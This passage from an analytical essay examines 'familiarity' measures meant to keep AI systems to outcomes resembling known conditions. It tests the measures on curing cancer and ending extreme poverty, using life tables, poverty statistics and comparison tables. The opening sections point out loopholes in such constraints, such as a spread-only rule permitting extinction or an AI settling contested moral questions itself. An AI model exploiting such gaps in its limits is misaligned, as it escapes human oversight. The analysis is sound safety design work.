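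People also disagree about things they know well. About six in ten Americans think abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and most of the rest think it should be illegal in all or most. If a designer trained each value model on a different person's judgments, the models' outputs would differ as much on abortion as on many new technologies, so the measure would rate an old moral dispute as unfamiliar.

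*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of research on uncertainty in language models, separates ambiguity in human judgments from a reward model's own uncertainty. A designer could use this distinction by having each model predict how a whole population would answer. With enough data, the models would all predict a split of about 60 to 40 on abortion, so the question would count as familiar even though people disagree about it. On a new question, one model might predict that 20% of people would approve and another that 90% would, and that question would count as unfamiliar.

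This fixes the measure, but a rule that let an AI system act wherever the models agreed would leave it free to settle the abortion debate itself. A designer who wants to keep AI systems to situations where human values give clear and agreed answers would need two limits, one on disagreement between the models and one on the disagreement the models predict between people.

Models' ratings can also be close together when a world is terrible. Nobody has experienced human extinction, but nearly every reasonable model would give it the lowest possible rating, so the spread would be close to zero and extinction would count as familiar. A rule that limited only the spread would permit it. Steiner relies on a separate technique to avoid obviously bad outcomes, and the simplest one would be to require a minimum rating as well.

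A minimum rating, however, relies on the value models to identify good worlds. The designer needs a measure of familiarity only because those models may be wrong about some worlds, so the minimum rating depends on the same models whose errors the measure was meant to guard against. The approach is most useful if the models are right about ordinary worlds and obvious catastrophes and wrong mainly about strange worlds that look wonderful. A separate limit on features could exclude some of the worlds that every model overrates, because it doesn't depend on the models' ratings.

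## Curing cancer and ending poverty under each measure

Cancer causes about one in six deaths, and about one in ten people live in extreme poverty. We can use current statistics to calculate how far a world without either would be from known conditions, although some of the measures also require judgments that cannot be drawn from statistics.

Cancer killed about 9.8 million people in 2024, according to *Global cancer statistics 2024*, or about 16% of the roughly 62 million people who die each year from all causes. *Cancer deaths expected to rise to over 18 million in 2050* gives a higher estimate of 10.4 million for 2023, which is closer to 17%. WHO (2026) ranks cancer second among causes of death, after cardiovascular disease.

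### Taking cancer out of a life table

Demographers use life tables to estimate how a cure for cancer would change life expectancy. They apply today's death rates at each age to an imaginary group of newborns and calculate how long the group lives on average. They then repeat the calculation with the cancer death rate set to zero at every age and the rates for all other causes unchanged. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, which used this method for ten Latin American countries, describes the result as a counterfactual exercise and not a forecast.

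Removing cancer would have added 3.84 years to men's life expectancy and 2.76 to women's in Japan in 1995, an average of 3.3, according to *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*. The worldwide gain is probably smaller. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death*, found that removing only the cancer deaths between ages 30 and 69 would add 1.16 years. Those deaths account for 66% of the years of life lost to cancer, so removing cancer at every age might add about 1.16 / 0.66, or 1.8 years, which we round to 2 because the estimate is rough.

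The gain in life expectancy is small, even though cancer is the world's second leading cause of death, because people saved from cancer still die of something else. If 1% of 75-year-olds die of cancer each year and 2% die of other causes, a cure lowers their risk of dying that year by a third. By 90, other causes might kill 15% a year and cancer 1.5%, so a cure lowers the risk by only about a tenth. If the world average rises by 2 years and one person in six would have died of cancer, those people gain about 12 years each on average, and everyone else gains none.

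Curing cancer adds fewer years of life where other causes of death are more dangerous. Sun and colleagues put the risk of dying of cancer between 30 and 69 at 6.8% in Western Europe and 5.8% in Western Africa, a fairly small difference. Yet removing those deaths would add 1.63 years in Western Europe and only 0.63 in Western Africa, where more people die before cancer could kill them and those saved have fewer years left. In Japan, removing cancer at every age would have added only about 2 years in 1965, when other diseases killed more people.

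The method probably overstates the gain in one respect. Smokers saved from lung cancer have a high risk of heart disease, but the calculation gives them the same risk as everyone else. It also ignores any harm from the cure.

Curing cancer would at first cut yearly deaths from about 62 million to 52 million. The number would then rise again as the people saved grew older and died of other causes. By a measure based on yearly deaths, the world would therefore be least familiar just after the cure and more familiar a few decades later.

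The gain from curing cancer looks larger when measured in money. ITIF (2026) cites an estimate by Stephen Moore and Tomas Philipson that eliminating cancer deaths would create $186 trillion of economic value in the United States between 2030 and 2064. That is about $15,000 per American per year, or about a fifth of the country's yearly output per person. The estimate includes the value of the extra years of life, which would not all show up in people's incomes, so a designer who measured income would see a much smaller change than one who measured economic value this way.

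### Life expectancy stays in range while cancer leaves it

Life expectancy already varies between countries by far more than a cure for cancer would add. In United Nations figures for 2026, it ranges from 54.6 years in Nigeria (*Life Expectancy Calculator & Ranking by Country 2026*) to 86.7 in Monaco (StatisticsTimes, *Countries by life expectancy*, 2026), a gap of about 32 years. The standard deviation across countries is roughly 7 years, so a 2-year gain from a cure would be about 0.3 standard deviations.

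Most countries would stay well inside the range after a cure. Japan would not, because its life expectancy is already near the top, at 84.9 in Worldometer's *Life expectancy*. Adding 3.3 years gives 88.2, which is 1.4 years above Monaco's. That scores −0.04 on ExDet, the ecologists' test for new conditions, which puts Japan just outside the range.

We can also compare the whole world with its own past. World life expectancy was about 32 years in 1900, according to the Facts Institute, and is 73.3 now. A rise to 75.3 would be a record, but by only 2 / 41.3 of the range between those figures, for a score of −0.05. The world would probably reach 75.3 without a cure, since DevelopmentAid's *Highest and lowest life expectancy by country* reports a gain of 8.4 years since 1995 and a United Nations projection of 77.4 by 2054. Ordinary progress sets a new record in most years, and a threshold of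 exactly zero would count each of those years as unfamiliar.

The result for cancer is very different. Among the 20 world regions in Sun and colleagues' study, the risk of dying of cancer between ages 30 and 69 runs from 4.56% in Central America to 9.09% in Eastern Europe. A risk of zero is about as far below the lowest region as the lowest is below the highest, so it scores −1.0. The regional average is 6.7% and the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, so zero is 6 standard deviations below the average. Hawkins and colleagues call any ratio above 5 "inconceivable". Countries vary more than regions, so comparing countries would give a smaller distance, but no country is close to zero.

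The size of the change also depends on which cancer statistic the designer picks. Sun and colleagues report cancer's share of all deaths between ages 30 and 69 as well, and it ranges from 8% in Western and Middle Africa to 46% in Southern Europe. The regional average is 24%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, so a share of zero is 1.9 standard deviations below average. A designer with a threshold of 2 standard deviations would therefore accept the cancer-free world when measuring share but reject it when measuring risk.

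A check on combinations would reject it in either case, at least for rich countries. Cancer's share of deaths tends to be high where people live long, because they have escaped other diseases. A cancer-free Japan would be about 2 standard deviations above average in life expectancy and 1.9 below average in cancer's share. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, which is an assumption but roughly fits the regional data, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

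*D*² = (2² + 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 1.9 + 1.9²) / (1 − 0.8²) = 13.7 / 0.36 = 38,

and *D* is about 6. With no correlation it would be only 2.8. Societies with little cancer have existed, but their members mostly died young of something else.

### Better treatments or a new biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks it could reduce both cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, with some rare and difficult cancers remaining. A 95% cut would lower the worldwide cancer risk between ages 30 and 69 from 6.49% to 0.32%. That scores −0.94, nearly as far from familiar conditions as a complete cure.

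Part of his argument is that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, the rate would be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, which is consistent with "most" but not with 95%. A 95% reduction would take about 148 years, so the forecast depends on AI doing more than speeding up the present trend.

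The trend could also serve as a no-action baseline. Ten years of it would lower death rates by 18%, so most of a 95% reduction achieved in that time would count as the AI system's impact. The number of deaths could still rise, because the world's population is growing and getting older. One forecast puts cancer deaths above 18 million a year by 2050. That would also be a record, so under a measure based on the number of deaths, the world would eventually become unfamiliar with or without a cure.

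The pace is seriously disputed. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that intelligence alone can't replace instruments, institutions and real-world data. Amodei accepts that experiments take time, but thinks many discoveries can proceed in parallel and that trials go faster when a treatment works very well. His example is the mRNA COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

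A measure of familiarity should depend more on what else changes with a cancer cure than on when the cure arrives. Suppose researchers find many more drugs, vaccines and cell therapies of the kinds doctors already use, and cancer deaths fall by 95%. Life expectancy rises by 2 or 3 years, and daily life stays much the same. People have some experience of this kind of change, since they eradicated smallpox in the 1970s and had no trouble judging the result.

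Amodei's full forecast is far more radical, with a doubled human lifespan of about 150 years, control over weight, appearance and reproduction, and cures for most mental illness. A life expectancy of 150 would score −2.0 against today's countries. The gain of 77 years would be nearly 40 times the gain from curing cancer alone.

He replies that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. This is a fair point about the average but a weaker one about individual lives, because, as he notes, the earlier gains came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. Some people in 1900 already lived to 75 or beyond, and the 20th century made such lives common, but nobody has lived to 150.

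Amodei's public emphasis has changed since the essay. TechSpot reported that at Davos in January 2025 he still said a doubled lifespan might be possible within 5 to 10 years. A year later, he turned to the risks of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In an August 2026 post, reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that promising an AI cure for cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring". He added that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, and that what would win back trust was actually curing cancer.

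### Extreme poverty at $3 a day

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, adjusted for inflation and local prices. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 811 million people, or one in ten, are extremely poor, and that the rate has not fallen since 2019. The number was about 2.3 billion in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*.

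The extreme poverty line is a choice, and the World Bank sets it at the median of the lines that low-income countries set for themselves (Our World in Data, *Share of population living in extreme poverty*, 2026). Ethiopia's line is $2.59 a day, while the comparable figure for the United States is about $27.10. When the World Bank raised its line from $2.15 to $3 in June 2025, its count of people in extreme poverty rose by 125 million, although nobody had become poorer (Our World in Data, *$3 a day*, 2025).

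A count of poor people also doesn't measure how poor they are, but the poverty gap does. The World Bank's *Poverty gap at $4.20 a day (2021 PPP) (%)* defines it as the average shortfall below the poverty line, as a percentage of the line, with everyone above the line counted as having no shortfall. If 10% of people are below the $3 line and they live on $2 a day on average, their average shortfall is a third of the line, and the gap is 10% × 1/3, or 3.3%. The gap can't exceed 10% while only 10% of people are poor. IndexMundi's *World*, using an older and higher line for lower-middle-income countries, gives a gap of 8.0% in 2018, down from 31.6% in 1981.

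Closing the gap would reduce the poverty rate to zero but, as in the example with ten people, would barely change the average. Even if the extremely poor had no income at all, raising them to $3 a day would add only 10% × $3, or $0.30 a day, to the world's average income. With an average shortfall of $1, it would add $0.10. More than half of the world's people live on at least $8.30 a day, so the average is at least $4.50 and would rise by at most about 7%.

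If richer people paid for the whole increase through transfers, the average would stay the same, but the earth mover's distance could reach $0.60 a day because it counts losses as well as gains. With an average shortfall of $1, the distance could reach $0.20 a day, and the transfers would cost about $300 billion a year in the World Bank's adjusted dollars.

### Every country without extreme poverty

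Many countries have already ended extreme poverty or nearly done so. A World Bank table for 2022, which fundsforNGOs reprints, gives a rate of 0.7% for a group of high-income countries, 1.1% for Europe and Central Asia, and 2.5% for East Asia and the Pacific. The 0.7% may include people who aren't really poor, because rich countries usually measure income instead of spending, and a retired person living off savings can have almost no income. In a later World Bank (2026) update, only two regions had rates of 5% or more: Sub-Saharan Africa, where nearly half the population is extremely poor, and the region that stretches from North Africa to Pakistan.

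A country whose rate fell to 0.7% would therefore have many close matches today, even if its own past had nothing similar. The world as a whole would have no match. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) estimates that about 60% of people were extremely poor in 1950 and about 10% are now, though the early figures are very uncertain. These are the highest and lowest rates in that period, so the known range is 50 points wide. A worldwide rate of 0.7% is 9.3 points below that range, which gives a score of −0.19.

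Anyone who used the score as a safety rule, preferring familiar worlds, would choose more poverty over almost none. Mahler projects that if countries stay on their current paths, the global poverty rate will rise to about 15% by 2050, with over 600 million more people in poverty. The world has been at 15% before, on the way down from 60%, so that future scores zero, meaning it is perfectly familiar.

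A poverty rate of 0.7% is not very hard to imagine, though. The global rate has fallen 50 points since 1950 and would need to fall 9 more, and people can visit countries that have already ended extreme poverty. Ending poverty by a higher standard would take the world farther from familiar conditions. Mahler notes that many countries without extreme poverty still have poverty by other definitions. If the line were $27.10, even the richest countries would have some poor people, so a rate of zero would probably be new for individual countries as well as for the world.

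### More jobs or hardly any

So far, poor countries have mostly reduced poverty through economic growth. The World Bank considers jobs central to reducing poverty because most poor households' only productive asset is their ability to work. It estimates that extreme poverty would fall by a fifth if employment in these households rose to 75% of working-age adults, and that raising poor workers' pay toward what similar workers earn could cut it by nearly half. Transfers could reach many of the people who can't work.

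In Amodei's "dream scenario", AI helps the developing world's economies grow by 20% a year. He says this would bring Sub-Saharan Africa, where yearly output is about $2,000 per person, to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. Output per person would be about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so ten is the more realistic figure. The end state would be familiar, since more than a billion people live in China now, but the speed of growth would not be. Several East Asian economies sustained growth of about 10% a year in the late 20th century, and at that rate Sub-Saharan Africa would reach only $5,200 per person in a decade.

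Automation could end poverty in a very different way, with machines producing most goods and governments sharing out the proceeds. Amodei expects people to keep useful jobs for a while, because even if AI does 90% of a job, a human still does the rest, and that work becomes more valuable. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that today's economy no longer makes sense, and that "some new and stranger thing will be needed". A universal basic income might be part of it.

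He later predicted that the disruption would come sooner. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his prediction that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same essay he recommended progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies' profits.

Dawn reports an International Labour Organization projection that 186 million people, or 4.9% of the world's workforce, will be unemployed in 2026, which implies a workforce of about 3.8 billion. If automation eliminated four out of five existing jobs, another 2.9 billion people would lose their work, leaving about 81% of the workforce without any. In South Africa, which has one of the world's highest unemployment rates, the figure is about a third.

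Most governments also have little experience replacing lost wages. Only about 17% of unemployed people worldwide receive social protection, according to the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*. If a country lost most of its jobs before building a way to distribute income, most of its people would become poorer, no matter how much its machines produced.

If the sharing worked perfectly, each person could have the same income in this world as in the one with more jobs, so a measure based on incomes would give the same result for both. A check on individual lives might also show no difference, since hundreds of millions of retired people already live without paid work. The difference would appear only if the measure included employment or the source of people's income.

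### The verdicts side by side

The table applies six measures to the four versions. For features and averages, a score below −0.1 counts as unfamiliar, which allows small departures from the known range. Each measure is used to compare one country with today's countries and the whole world with its own past. "Flips" means that the two comparisons give different verdicts. The first cancer column assumes a 95% cut in cancer deaths, and the second adds a doubled lifespan. Both poverty columns assume the same incomes, with everyone reaching at least $3 a day apart from the small remainder found in rich countries.

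| Measure | Cancer: better treatments of known kinds | Cancer: technology that also doubles lifespans | Poverty: growth and transfers | Poverty: automation replaces most paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single variable (risk of dying of cancer, or poverty rate) | Unfamiliar: −0.94, far below any region | Unfamiliar: same fall in cancer | Flips: familiar for a country, since some are below 1%; unfamiliar for the world, at −0.19 | Flips: same poverty rates |
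| Combination | Unfamiliar: no society has had long lives and almost no cancer | Unfamiliar: life expectancy is already far out of range | Flips: familiar for a country, as in South Korea; unfamiliar for the world, whose poverty rate is out of range | Unfamiliar: no society has had so little poverty and so few jobs |
| Average | Familiar: life expectancy rises 2 to 3 years, about −0.05 | Unfamiliar: 150 years, about −2 | Familiar: average income rises by at most $0.30 a day | Familiar: same average income |
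| Distribution | Familiar: ages at death move by 2 to 3 years on average | Unfamiliar: the average life is longer than any on record | Familiar: incomes move by at most $0.60 a day on average | Familiar: same incomes |
| Means | Familiar (judgment): more drugs and vaccines, tested in trials | Unfamiliar (judgment): changes aging itself | Familiar (judgment): countries have used both, though not at 20% growth | Unfamiliar (judgment): machines replace the work that most families live on |
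| Disagreement between value models | Familiar (judgment): nearly every model would approve | Unfamiliar (judgment): models could differ on very long lives | Familiar (judgment): models would agree on the result | Unfamiliar (judgment): models could differ on whether people need work |

The distribution row also requires some judgment, because nobody has set a threshold for the earth mover's distance between societies. A shift of 2 or 3 years in ages at death looks small compared with the 32-year difference in life expectancy between Nigeria and Monaco. Since a cure makes nobody die earlier, the distance equals the rise in the average age at death, so the two rows must agree in the first cancer column.

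Some of the calculated verdicts depend on the choice of threshold or variable. With a threshold of −0.2 instead of −0.1, the world without extreme poverty, which scores −0.19, would count as familiar. With a threshold of zero, the modest gain in world life expectancy would count as unfamiliar. If the last column used unemployment instead of the poverty rate as its single variable, its verdict would no longer flip, because an unemployment rate of 81% would be new both for countries and for the world.

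The last row is the most speculative, since nobody has trained value models on these four worlds. Amodei's essay contains evidence for both sides. He concedes that some people may not find his future desirable, but he also thinks that many different attempts to imagine a good world produce roughly the same one, because simple intuitions are hard to argue with. For instance, almost everyone agrees that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases.

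That argument works well for a cure of known kinds and for an end to extreme poverty, where people disagree mainly about who should pay, which is a familiar dispute. It works less well for a life of 150 years or a world without jobs. Amodei thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and points out that hunter-gatherers might have found our lives empty because we don't hunt. A model trained on his judgments and one trained on the judgments of a carpenter who takes pride in his work could agree about every society that has existed and still rate a world without jobs very differently. Surveys could measure how much people disagree about these worlds now.

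All three flips are in the poverty columns because many countries have ended extreme poverty, but none has ended cancer. If one country ended cancer, every other country would have a close match for its own cancer-free future, and the single-variable verdict on better treatments would also flip. People elsewhere could then see how a society changes when hardly anyone dies of cancer, and judge those changes before deciding whether to follow.
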